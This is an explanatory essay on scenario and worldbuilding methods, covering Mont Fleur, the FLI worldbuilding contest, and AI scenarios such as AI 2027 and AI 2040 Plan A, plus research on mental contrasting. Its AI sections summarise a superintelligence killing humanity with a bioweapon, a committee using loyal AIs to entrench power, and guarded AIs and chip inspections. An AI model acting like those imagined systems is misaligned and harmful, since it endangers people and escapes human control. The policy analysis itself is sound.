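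Groups often use the Three Horizons diagram to organise such ideas. It is a graph with three curves that show how dominant different ways of doing things are over time. The first curve starts high and falls. It represents the present system, such as one in which health authorities learn of an outbreak when patients reach hospital. The third starts near zero and rises. It represents the system people want, in which cities find the virus before most patients are ill. The second curve rises in the middle and falls again. It represents temporary arrangements, such as a government's emergency testing programme during a pandemic. The group has to decide whether each temporary arrangement would help the new system grow or only keep the old one going a little longer.

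Groups draw these curves without measuring anything, so the present system they show in decline may not be declining. Seeds have a similar problem, because an initiative may work only while it is small. The sewage programme, for example, might depend on one enthusiastic professor and a laboratory with spare machines, which not every city has. The speaker who recommends the seeds method in the talk is a practitioner and a fan of it, and offers no test of whether it leads to better plans.

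Some people try to live in the future they want instead of only describing it, which researchers call prefiguration. Examples include eco-villages and protest movements that run themselves by the rules they want for society. *Walking together by asking questions* (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, 2026) reviews 118 publications on prefiguration and backcasting and proposes combining the two. Backcasting would give the experiments a shared direction, and planners would learn from the experiments what the future is like to live in. For instance, a city could try paid isolation for one winter before a national plan is built on it. The proposal is based on the literature review, and the paper doesn't report a trial of it.

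### Worldbuilding

Novelists and film studios often design a fictional world, with its own politics, technology and history, so that the events of a story make sense. Finn's team uses this technique, called worldbuilding, to think about policy. Small groups of engineers, social scientists, artists and writers spend a day or two building a world from a fixed premise, for example that in 2050 a city like Phoenix runs on renewable energy from large plants in urban areas. They add a timeline, people, places and sources of conflict, and later write stories or essays set in that world.

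A story needs details that a policy paper can leave out, such as who owns the new power plant, who pays for it and who repairs it. As an example of what this can achieve, Finn cites the legal scholar Ryan Calo. Finn's centre had asked Calo to respond to a story by Paolo Bacigalupi, and Calo wrote that it had revealed a connection in robotics law that had never occurred to him. This is only one expert and one story, but it is evidence of better analysis, and such evidence is rarer in this field than reports that participants felt inspired.

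The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, ran a public contest of this kind in 2022, with up to $100,000 in prizes. Every world had to be set in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers described as AI at least as good as a human at every task. Under the ground rules in the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes.

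Each team submitted a timeline with two events and one statistic for every year from 2022 to 2045. It also wrote two stories of 750 to 1,000 words about a day in someone's life, answered a set of questions in up to 250 words each, and made a piece of art, music or video. The organisers doubled the prize for teams of five to encourage people to work together.

The Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) explains the reasons for the contest. Aguirre compared society to a parent, who must imagine a child being run over but would be a poor parent if they imagined nothing else. Yelizarova thought that good futures are harder to write than bad ones because the writer needs answers to some of today's hardest problems. Aguirre acknowledged that the rules were in tension, since AGI should change almost everything, yet the world of 2045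 had to look fairly familiar. He wanted entrants to explain how people had kept control of AGI and which institutions had made that possible.

The rules had teams assume peace between the great powers, so teams didn't have to explain how it would last while somebody built AGI, which may be one of the hardest steps. Even a full timeline can leave events unexplained, since a team could list a treaty for 2031 without saying why anybody signed it.

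The contest attracted 144 teams, totalling 352 people from 44 countries, and the organisers chose 20 finalists. Mako Yass, from Auckland, won first prize with a world called "To Light". *Imagine A World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about the winning entries, introduces it with the question of what would happen if AI developers agreed on inspections to expose dangers before release. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that a joint team from two Cambridge research centres took a second prize.

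The finalists disagreed about almost everything else. Wagner, a fellow contestant, recommends several of them in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. In one, AGI has little practical effect while narrower AI remakes the world, and most people can't tell the difference. A Kenyan team imagined digital nations replacing today's political divisions. In Wagner's own entry, governments first improve their decisions with tools such as prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and only then agree on a plan for building superintelligence safely. The variety is useful because a single official vision would have hidden these disagreements. The institute has said it doesn't endorse any one idea from the winning worlds.

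The Future of Life Institute has since supported further work of this kind. *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* lists a screenwriting competition, a website with 13 good and bad AI scenarios, and a 2025 course in which students use worldbuilding and backcasting to write scenarios for 2035. The organisers hoped the winning worlds would inspire practical efforts to steer technology. More courses and podcasts suggest interest, but they aren't evidence that any of the worlds changed a policy or a research plan.

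### Mont Fleur: three failures and one success

A hopeful scenario can also be part of a mixed set. The best-known example comes from South Africa, between Nelson Mandela's release from prison in 1990 and the first election open to all races in 1994. In 1991, the economist Pieter le Roux was asked to organise another conference on the country's economic future. He wanted to do something different and, with the political scientist Vincent Maphai, brought together 22 politicians, activists, academics, trade unionists and business people. They met at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Cape Town, with Adam Kahane of Shell as facilitator.

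Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) contains the published scenarios and a later introduction by Kahane. The group that wrote the scenarios held three three-day meetings between September 1991 and March 1992. They began with 30 short stories about the next ten years, kept nine that seemed plausible and consistent, and reduced those to four. Members could reject a story for being implausible but not for being unwelcome. For example, they rejected as implausible a story in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate South Africa. The rule also let members raise ideas that their own side would not normally discuss. A member of Mandela's party, the African National Congress (ANC), proposed a story about economic growth through repression.

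| Scenario | What happens by 2002 |
|---|---|
| Ostrich | There is no negotiated settlement, and the government still doesn't represent the population. |
| Lame Duck | There is a settlement, but the transition is slow and indecisive. |
| Icarus | The transition is quick, but the new government follows popular economic policies that it can't sustain. |
| Flight of the Flamingos | The government's policies are sustainable, and the country moves towards democracy and growth that includes everyone. |

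The bad scenarios show what the good one requires. The country goes wrong at a different point in each, in the first over whether to settle, in the second over how decisive the transition is, and in the third over economic policy. It reaches the Flamingos scenario only by getting all three right.

The group published a 14-page report in a national newspaper, made a 30-minute video with cartoons, and presented the scenarios to more than fifty organisations, including the leaders of the ANC and people from the governing National Party. Kahane recalls hearing of a church sermon that urged people to be Flamingos and a caller to a rural radio station who was worried about Lame Duck.

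Claims about what this work achieved vary a lot in quality. There is decent evidence that powerful people knew the scenarios and used their language. F. W. de Klerk, the president at the time, reportedly said "I am not an Ostrich". Tito Mboweni, a former member of the group, became governor of the Reserve Bank in 1999 and promised in his inaugural address that "we are not Icarus", according to Thought Leader, a South African opinion site.

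The evidence that Mont Fleur changed policy is weaker. Trevor Manuel, another member and later finance minister, said that there was no straight line from Mont Fleur to the government's 1996 economic programme, but that a fair amount of the programme originated there. He said he had "internalised" the scenarios. His testimony is valuable because he helped to make the policy, but he was also a participant in Mont Fleur, speaking years later in a book by Kahane, its facilitator. Kahane also writes that the scenarios led at least one political party to reconsider its approach to the negotiations, but he doesn't name the party, so readers can't check the claim.

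Other influences pushed in the same direction. The new government had to reassure investors whatever its ministers had read, and there were several competing scenario projects. Foresight for Development's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* describes how Clem Sunter's team at the mining company Anglo American presented the country with a "High Road" and a "Low Road" in the 1980s, which drew an enormous public response, and how financial companies sponsored more scenarios in the early 1990s. A minister who wanted to avoid a debt crisis could have got the idea from any of these projects or from an economics textbook.

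Kahane acknowledges that Mont Fleur did not resolve the crisis, and regrets that the group didn't include the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important opponent of the emerging agreement. In *A New Way to Work with the Future*, he writes that he was sure the exercise had contributed to change in South Africa, but didn't know whether the same approach would work elsewhere. Later research partly supports his caution. ASSAR, a research programme on climate adaptation in dry regions, concluded from a case in Mali that scenario exercises can stimulate major change, but only as part of a longer process of involving people and learning from the results. Poskitt (2018) found that scenario workshops can help people learn, but that facilitators and the aims of the wider project strongly influence whether participants see the process as fair.

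A subtler problem is that the set leaves readers who reject Ostrich, Lame Duck and Icarus with only the Flamingos. Kahane counts this as a success because it helped people with very different politics agree on a broad direction. But the set has no scenario in which the government spends heavily on the poor and the economy copes. The group included several of the left's most influential economists, so it may have had good reasons to think this impossible. Still, anyone who believed it was possible would have had to argue against the whole set, and the name "Icarus" already implied to the public that such spending would end badly.

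More systematic methods still involve this kind of choice. The European think tank CFG built exploratory scenarios about advanced AI, whereas AI 2040 is a prescriptive scenario. CFG started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research and whether at least twenty countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement. These allow 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

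One combination the team discarded was a world in which anyone can download very powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team says it left this out because stories of misuse seemed more relevant to policymakers and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because such a world was unlikely. This is understandable in a guide to preparing for trouble, but a minister deciding whether to ban such models would also need to know what benefits a ban might prevent.

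## What do the hopeful scenarios for advanced AI contain?

People who work on advanced AI have published several detailed accounts of how it could go well. Most describe a world where diseases have been cured and goods are cheap. The accounts differ much more on how to get there, and some barely discuss it.

### Amodei's list of benefits

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what AI could do for the world "if everything goes right". Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had mostly avoided the subject because he thought markets would deliver most of the benefits anyway, while the risks depend on what people do about them. He also thought an AI company praising AI can sound like propaganda. But he believed fear wasn't enough to motivate people and they needed something to fight for.

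Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. The essay has sections on physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning.

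Amodei accepts that intelligence can't remove every delay in medicine. Cells take time to grow, trials on people take years, and sometimes the data don't exist. But he thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that cleverer researchers would find such tools sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. If AI made such discoveries ten times as fast, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Amodei doubts that it could make 100 years of progress in one, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He expects the faster progress to end most cancer and nearly all natural infectious disease, and perhaps to double the human lifespan to 150.

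This way of arguing is useful because a reader can dispute one bottleneck at a time. A doctor who thinks trials cause most of the delay could accept everything Amodei says about discoveries and still expect the cures to come much later.

The essay has far less about how people avoid a disaster. Amodei assumes that the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend it to have, and writes that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". The essay is therefore closer to a list of benefits than to a hopeful scenario. Amodei called it a starting point for a better version by a group of experts. He later wrote a companion essay about the dangers, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

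### The hopeful branch of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues gave their best guess at how superhuman AI would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that makes forecasts about AI. The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

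Kokotajlo et al. (2025) say they had no particular ending in mind when they wrote *AI 2027*. In the first ending they finished, the United States and China race to build superintelligence, and it kills everyone with a bioweapon. They then wrote a second branch to show a more hopeful ending "starting from roughly the same premises", which took several attempts. In this branch, a committee drawn from a US company and the government controls the superintelligence, and life becomes wonderful in almost every way. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, points out an ominous detail, that the committee could use perfectly loyal AIs to stay in power.

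Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were trying to predict accurately. But they wrote the catastrophic ending first, by following their assumptions without a particular outcome in mind, and then had to search for a hopeful one. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares the hopeful ending to a desperate last throw in American football, written to show that a good ending was possible in theory.

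A year later, the group no longer treated this branch of *AI 2027* as a good ending. It had looked hopeful mainly because the alternative was extinction. In the introduction to their next scenario, they write that *AI 2027* predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

*AI 2027* became famous, and US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its near-term forecasts have done fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. This record is a good reason to take the group's technical forecasts seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about what governments would do with superintelligence.

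### A deal in 2029, superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026 and calls it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The group doesn't expect governments to carry out the plan, but it does mean the later events as predictions of what would follow if they did. So a critic who says that no president would sign the deal mostly agrees with the group, while one who says that the economy wouldn't grow so fast afterwards is disputing a forecast.

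The story has roughly five steps.

1. In 2029, after a series of alarming incidents, the United States and China agree not to race. Each declares where its AI chips are, and companies stop training new models. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes this first pause as temporary, with long negotiations to follow.
2. From 2030, companies resume training under joint rules. They have to publish how they train their models, and both countries raise the permitted level of capability together.
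3. In the mid-2030s, everyone stops at AI that matches the best human experts.
4. Millions or billions of these AIs, working under heavy guard, help people cure diseases and find out how to make smarter AIs trustworthy.
5. Around 2040, people trust the AIs enough to give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, and then superintelligence arrives. Without the deal, it would have come in 2030.

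Kokotajlo explained the reasoning on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in July 2026 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The deal has to provide more time, because he doesn't think anyone could make superintelligence safe in a few months. Companies have to publish their research so that outsiders can check it for dangerous practices. Publishing also lets other companies and countries catch up, so that no small group controls the technology.

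The deal also has to be reversible. The world keeps making chips during the deal, so if it collapsed, the new race would be even faster than the old one. The countries therefore agree to destroy the data centres built since the deal began if it breaks down. The scenario's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China would agree to the deal because it shares many of the United States' fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would help it. Neither side would have to trust the other, because the team estimates that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing advanced AI chips. Only a few companies can design or make these chips, and most of them sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

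The deal has a time limit because delay is also risky. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by Alexander's count. The team calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could succeed after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and methods would also eventually let small laboratories train a dangerous AI, and inspectors couldn't watch them all.

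Here is how the texts compare.

| | Amodei | Kokotajlo and colleagues, hopeful branch | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the writers assume | Powerful AI arrives and wants what people intend | AI takes over AI research in 2027 | The US government makes only good decisions |
| What goes right | Research speeds up about tenfold | The developers pull back at the last moment | The deal holds until 2040 |
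| Who must act | Mainly researchers, companies and regulators | One US company and the US government | The United States and China, then everyone else |
| What they leave mostly unexplained | How people handled the dangers | How anyone removes the committee | Why US politicians become so wise |

Alexander openly admits the last assumption. The scenario makes the United States wise because the story requires it, but every other country behaves believably and cheats when cheating is to its advantage. For the 2030s, the scenario does explain this wisdom, by making AI forecasters so reliable that voters and politicians follow their advice. That may be too optimistic, since people often ignore good forecasts they don't like. It also can't explain the deal, which is signed years before the best of these advisers exist.

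In an interview, Kokotajlo gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), a company's guide for executives, reports 3–15%, perhaps because the estimates cover slightly different outcomes. Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo cites about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse. In the comments under Mowshowitz's survey, someone who appears to be on the team puts the chance that the deal collapses or badly weakens before 2040 at around 50%.

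### An economy that doubles every year

In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments then agree to limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. The growth pays for a "citizen's dividend" for everyone. The dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for collapsing prices.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the world economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year.

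For comparison, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of AI up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows by 15% a year. Ten years at that rate would make an economy about four times as large. The AI Futures Project's figure is much larger than this extreme case, but the comparison doesn't refute it, because the two models cover different periods and make different assumptions about AI.

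The dividend is hard to reconcile with the limit on growth. It rises 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubles once a year grows only fourfold. The rest of the increase would have to come from a much larger share of output or from the adjustment for prices, so the $1.6 million figure is not reliable enough to use for planning.

Pethokoukis, who writes in favour of faster economic growth, thinks the economic premise is absurd and that people can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its premises is. This goes too far, because inspectors could count chips just as well in an economy growing at 5%. Mowshowitz agrees with the journalist Shakeel Hashim that slower growth would hardly affect the recommendations.

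Fast growth still matters to the politics of the plan. Alexander argues for the plan on the grounds that powerful AI creates a surplus large enough to satisfy everybody. But AI could eliminate jobs quickly while output grows slowly. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030, and workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. A government in that position would have many angry voters and far too little money for the dividend.

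### The rival plans

The authors compare Plan A with four other choices the United States could make. Plan B is to confront China instead of making a deal. Plan C leaves researchers much less time to make AI safe. Plan D is to carry on racing, and Timewell reports that the authors consider this the most likely path, at 25–50%. Plan S is to stop developing more capable AI altogether.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) had already proposed something close to Plan S in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. In their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research until AI can advance without the risk of catastrophe. People could keep using today's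 AI.

A halt would spare the world from having to control AIs as good as its best experts. The AI Futures Project's main objection is that an indefinite halt would break down, whereas steady progress gives countries a reason to stay in the deal. Supporters of a halt can answer that Plan A also has to hold for more than a decade, and that the world would build many more chips in the meantime.

Tom Davidson, another critic, calls those chips "dry tinder" because they would feed the race if the deal failed. In *Plan A*'s list of ideas for further research, Thomas Larsen accepts that a version of the deal that restricts chips instead of methods could be better and easier to enforce (Larsen, 2026). The team estimates that a tenth of the computing power would make the final acceleration towards superintelligence about six times slower (80% range: 3.5 to 8 times). A change that would have taken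 six months would then take about three years, giving much more time to react to a broken treaty.

The other proposals Larsen considers serious competitors to Plan A are strict US regulation before any deal with China, treaties that limit each country's stock of chips, and a single international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He notes that nobody had publicly developed any of these proposals into a scenario in nearly as much depth. That makes them harder to compare with Plan A. Critics can identify the danger posed by Plan A's chips because the plan specifies how many there would be, but they can't yet do the same for most of its rivals.

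### A minimum for other plans to beat

Alexander's main argument for publishing such an unlikely story is that it can serve as a "floor" for judging policies. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres, or promises to retrain people who lose their jobs, voters can ask what future the policy leads to and whether it is as good as Plan A. He thinks the people behind most current proposals can't answer, because they haven't pictured AI going well.

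This is a good test of whether somebody has a goal, but it is less useful for choosing between policies, because a plan that ends better may be much less likely to happen. Suppose that campaigning for an ambitious deal has a 10% chance of producing a future worth 80, and campaigning for a modest law has a 60% chance of producing one worth 30. If failure is worth nothing, the expected value is 8 for the first campaign and 18 for the second. The ranking could change if campaigning for the deal also made the law more likely. Some people who prefer Plan S like Plan A for this kind of reason. They doubt that Plan A would work but hope that it prompts governments to act.

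Seb Krier rejects the idea of having a plan at all and thinks society should muddle through. Mowshowitz replies that people who muddle through still need to know their next options. He doesn't endorse Plan A, but wants others to take its details seriously. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A the most comprehensive vision available of how things could go really well even if making AI safe turns out to be very difficult.

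Readers also wonder who the text is for. In *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, one says it is too strange to persuade anyone who works in ordinary politics. Another guesses that politicians' staff read it and that it makes politicians more likely to ask the authors for advice. Kokotajlo did testify to a US Senate subcommittee that September, according to the AI Futures Project's blog, but *AI 2027* had already made him well known by then.

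### Too many unlikely things

The most common complaint is that the plan needs too much luck. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten calls it "a work of fantasy" because it assumes the United States makes only good decisions, and under that assumption the smaller problems hardly matter. The commenter points out that it took Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, to open relations with China, and asks who could do something similar within three or four years in a country as divided as the United States is now.

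Other readers doubt that politicians would choose this solution even if AI frightened them. One commenter on the launch post argues that a government that feared AI and disliked AI companies would probably take the companies over. That would be easier to explain to voters than a joint inspection scheme with China, and the United States has taken drastic measures before, such as banning alcohol. China might also refuse. Two critics in Mowshowitz's survey think China would accept equality with the United States but not a deal that kept it permanently behind. Alexander's "enforced tie" would solve this problem if both governments could agree on what counts as a tie.

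Mowshowitz replies that whatever happens will include things that looked unlikely beforehand. Few people in January 2020 expected governments to close most businesses and hand out trillions in cash within months. This shows politics can change fast once a danger is obvious. But most of those governments were acting on their own territory against a disease that was already killing people, and none had to let a rival's inspectors into its most valuable buildings.

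Kokotajlo's own comparison is with the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated constantly despite having been near-enemies and while the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. This comparison is closer because the two powers distrusted each other. But they shared a visible enemy, and the plan needs leaders to respond the same way to an AI that hasn't yet done anything to them.

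### Readers who don't want the good ending

Some people believe the scenario but find it bleak. Kokotajlo himself calls the world of the mid-2030s "bewildering and scary", though possibly good. People would have fine new homes and more money than they needed, but almost none would have jobs, and old political parties and ideologies might disappear within a few years. Several readers on Astral Codex Ten worry about everybody depending on public payments. One asks how a government that relied on a few hugely profitable AI companies could force those companies to keep paying.

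Some of this discomfort arises because a very different life sounds alien, a problem Karnofsky found with almost any detailed utopia. The worry about dependence is more serious, because it concerns who has power in that world and better writing wouldn't remove it. The proposed safeguard is to have many competing companies in many countries, which is meant to prevent any of them from forcing its demands on everyone else.

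The handover in 2040 also troubles people. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario before publication, and Mowshowitz both want the handover to happen much more slowly, and Mowshowitz says the authors do too. Readers could easily miss this because the story doesn't distinguish the events the authors want from those they merely consider realistic. Ngo thinks this ambiguity is the main weakness of what he calls an optimistic forecast. He suggested removing the dates, but Mowshowitz thinks critics would have mocked a plan without them. One of the authors' supplements does separate their hopes from their expectations.

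The plan in *AI 2040* eventually relies on AIs to help settle difficult philosophical questions, including what people should value, but making AIs good at philosophy may be very hard. In the Alignment Forum discussion, an author admits wishing the team had thought and written about this more carefully.

### People who don't want to slow down

Others object to any delay. One reader on Astral Codex Ten argues that if governments had restricted AI ten years ago, biologists wouldn't have AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Another replies that AlphaFold does only one thing, so a ban on superintelligence wouldn't have to cover it. The first reader doubts that a real ban would have been so precise, since AlphaFold uses the same general technology as the systems that people fear.

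Alexander argues that Plan A would probably give people who want faster progress more than they are asking for. If they hope for a cure for cancer by 2050, the plan offers one by 2035. This argument holds only if AI is about to become extremely powerful. If AI will produce only some useful inventions in the 2040s, the plan delays them for no benefit, and Mowshowitz agrees that people who expect this should oppose the plan.

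One sceptic on Astral Codex Ten made the disagreement testable by saying in advance what would change their mind. They would support some international agreement if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or caused a security threat far worse than any so far. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon should expect at least one of these to happen. But in the scenario forecasts, the fastest changes happen first inside AI companies, so economic growth might not pass 10% until it is too late for a deal.

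Other critics fear the controls more than the AI. The writer Ramez Naam considers the restrictions on computing authoritarian and the threat made up. Readers on Astral Codex Ten ask who would set the limits and what would stop that person from abusing that power. Stopping superintelligence requires central control, but protecting people from powerful companies and governments may require making AI widely available. Plan A tries to do both by controlling the large data centres and publishing the research, but someone still has to decide what everyone else may do with their computers.

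### Key capabilities may arrive before the deal

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, who expected a "superhuman AI researcher" sooner than his colleagues, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The term means AI so good that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

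The main reason was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, but they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

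This leaves Plan A with a timing problem. Its authors now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In the scenario, the world stops at roughly that level of AI in the mid-2030s, after years of inspections and shared research. If they are right, companies could reach that level before the president who signs the deal is even elected.

The inspection equipment may not be ready either. In July, Alexander wrote that preparing it would take one or two years. Even if engineers had started at full speed that month, they would finish between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

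The plan's aims don't depend on the year 2029, which the authors chose because their story needed dates. They wrote in July that they wanted something like the plan soon, since nobody knew how much time was left. But the order of events has to change. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. The companies and the current US government would therefore act first, instead of a wise president who takes office in 2029.

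Kokotajlo had already moved in this direction in July, when he said that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, a domestic pause could buy some time before the inspectors are ready, but otherwise it would give China a chance to catch up, as opponents of a pause will argue. Starting with strict domestic regulation now looks like the most urgent plan, but it is one of those that Larsen listed as lacking a detailed scenario, so its supporters have tested it less thoroughly.

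The estimate of a 5–20% chance also dates from July. Having less time should lower the chance, but a more obvious danger could make governments more willing to act, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

### Sets with more than one ending

A writer can also put good and bad futures side by side. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the worldbuilding contest, did this with *Tomorrow's AI*, a website with 13 scenarios. Readers who see so many are less likely to assume that any one of them will happen, and can ask which choices separate the good futures from the bad. But one long plan is more useful for learning about details such as how inspectors would find a hidden data centre.

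*AI 2040* also sketches what happens under the other plans and what happens if China cheats, but all of its scenarios assume that superintelligence is coming soon. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank CFG, includes a plateau in capabilities among its five futures. One reader on Astral Codex Ten wished that Plan A had included such a scenario and explained how the plan should change if AI progress slowed. Governments would then have built an expensive inspection system for a danger that was still a long way off, and would have to decide how long to keep paying for it.

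## Does imagining a good future make people act?

Boulding and Amodei both thought that a picture of a good future would move people to act. Psychologists have tested similar ideas by asking people to imagine a future and then measuring what they do or, more often, what they say they will do. The effect seems to depend on what kind of future people imagine and whether it leaves them anything to do.

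### Daydreams and expectations

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has produced the best-known evidence that imagining a pleasant future can do harm. *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (Oettingen and Mayer, 2002) distinguishes positive expectations, which are judgements of how likely something is, from positive fantasies, which are streams of thoughts and images that people can enjoy whether or not they think any of it will happen.

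In their first study, 83 male final-year students at a Munich university rated how likely they were to find an adequate job in their field and how often they had positive and negative daydreams about starting work. Of the 40 who reported back two years later, 13 had received no job offers and 15 had received more than one. Students who had expected to succeed had more offers and higher salaries. Those whose daydreams had been mostly positive had fewer offers and lower salaries, and had sent out fewer applications.

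Three more studies followed students in love with someone they weren't yet dating, students before an exam, and patients about to have a hip replaced. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between each kind of thinking and a later result.

| Goal | Later result | Positive expectations | Positive fantasies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a job | Number of offers | 0.41 | −0.39 |
| Romance | Starting a relationship | 0.55 | −0.23 |
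| Exam | Improvement in course grade | 0.21 | −0.16 |
| Recovery from surgery | Movement in the hip joint | 0.27 | −0.43 |

Oettingen and Thomas Wadden had already reported the same pattern in 1991 among women in a weight-loss programme.

These correlations compare people with similar expectations but different fantasies, or similar fantasies but different expectations. This adjustment is reasonable because people who expect to succeed also tend to have more pleasant fantasies, so each can hide the effect of the other. Without it, most of the correlations are weaker, and the one between fantasies and romance shrinks to −0.10. The fantasies were also not assigned at random, so a student who disliked writing applications might have daydreamed more and applied less without the daydreaming causing the drop in applications.

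An older experiment that Oettingen and Mayer cite comes closer to showing cause and effect. People who imagined failing an anagram test did better on it than people who imagined succeeding. But when people first had to say how well they expected to do, those who imagined success did better. Workshop organizers could ask participants for a forecast before they start imagining, since this takes little effort, but one experiment with anagrams is too little evidence to design a whole workshop around.

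Oettingen and Mayer think fantasies reduce effort because people enjoy the success in advance and feel less need to pursue it. A smooth daydream also leaves out the difficulties, so people don't prepare for them. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) add that such fantasies often come from an unmet need. The daydreamer feels what it would be like to satisfy the need, but the need remains. The job study only partly supports the idea that fantasies reduce effort. The number of applications accounted for some of the daydreamers' poorer results, but this link was too weak to rule out chance.

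The theory applies only to goals that are hard to reach. When a piece of cake is on the table, imagining the taste should be enough to make someone take it. This may be why the Arizona householders who imagined evenings of cable television were more likely to subscribe, since they only had to accept an offer. Preventing a catastrophe is much more like looking for a job, so on this theory a pleasant picture of success could make people do less.

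### Mental contrasting

Oettingen's remedy is to imagine the obstacle as well as the good outcome, a technique called mental contrasting. *Effects of mental contrasting on sleep and associations with stress* describes the steps. A person names a wish that is important and feasible, vividly imagines the best outcome, then identifies the main obstacle within themselves and imagines that too. For example, a health ministry official might imagine an outbreak that ends after three weeks, and then imagine their own reluctance to ask for laboratory funding in a year without an outbreak.

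Many versions finish with an if-then plan, such as "If the finance minister says the money can wait, I will show what the last outbreak cost."

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) combined 24 field studies of the version of mental contrasting that includes plans. The studies covered health, study, relationships and personal goals. On average, people who used the technique did 0.34 standard deviations better than the control groups. Small studies with disappointing results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 0.24. At that size, the average person who did the exercise would do better than about 60% of those who didn't.

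Even 0.24 may overstate the effect on a large audience. Of the 15,907 participants in the 24 studies, 13,909 were in two studies of online courses, which found effects of 0.09 and 0.06. The technique also worked better when an experimenter led people through it (0.47) than when they followed written instructions (0.28), so it may work better in a workshop than on a website.

The if-then plans may not add much. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of health studies by Cross and Sheffield, which found an effect of 0.28 with plans and also 0.28 without them after up to four weeks.

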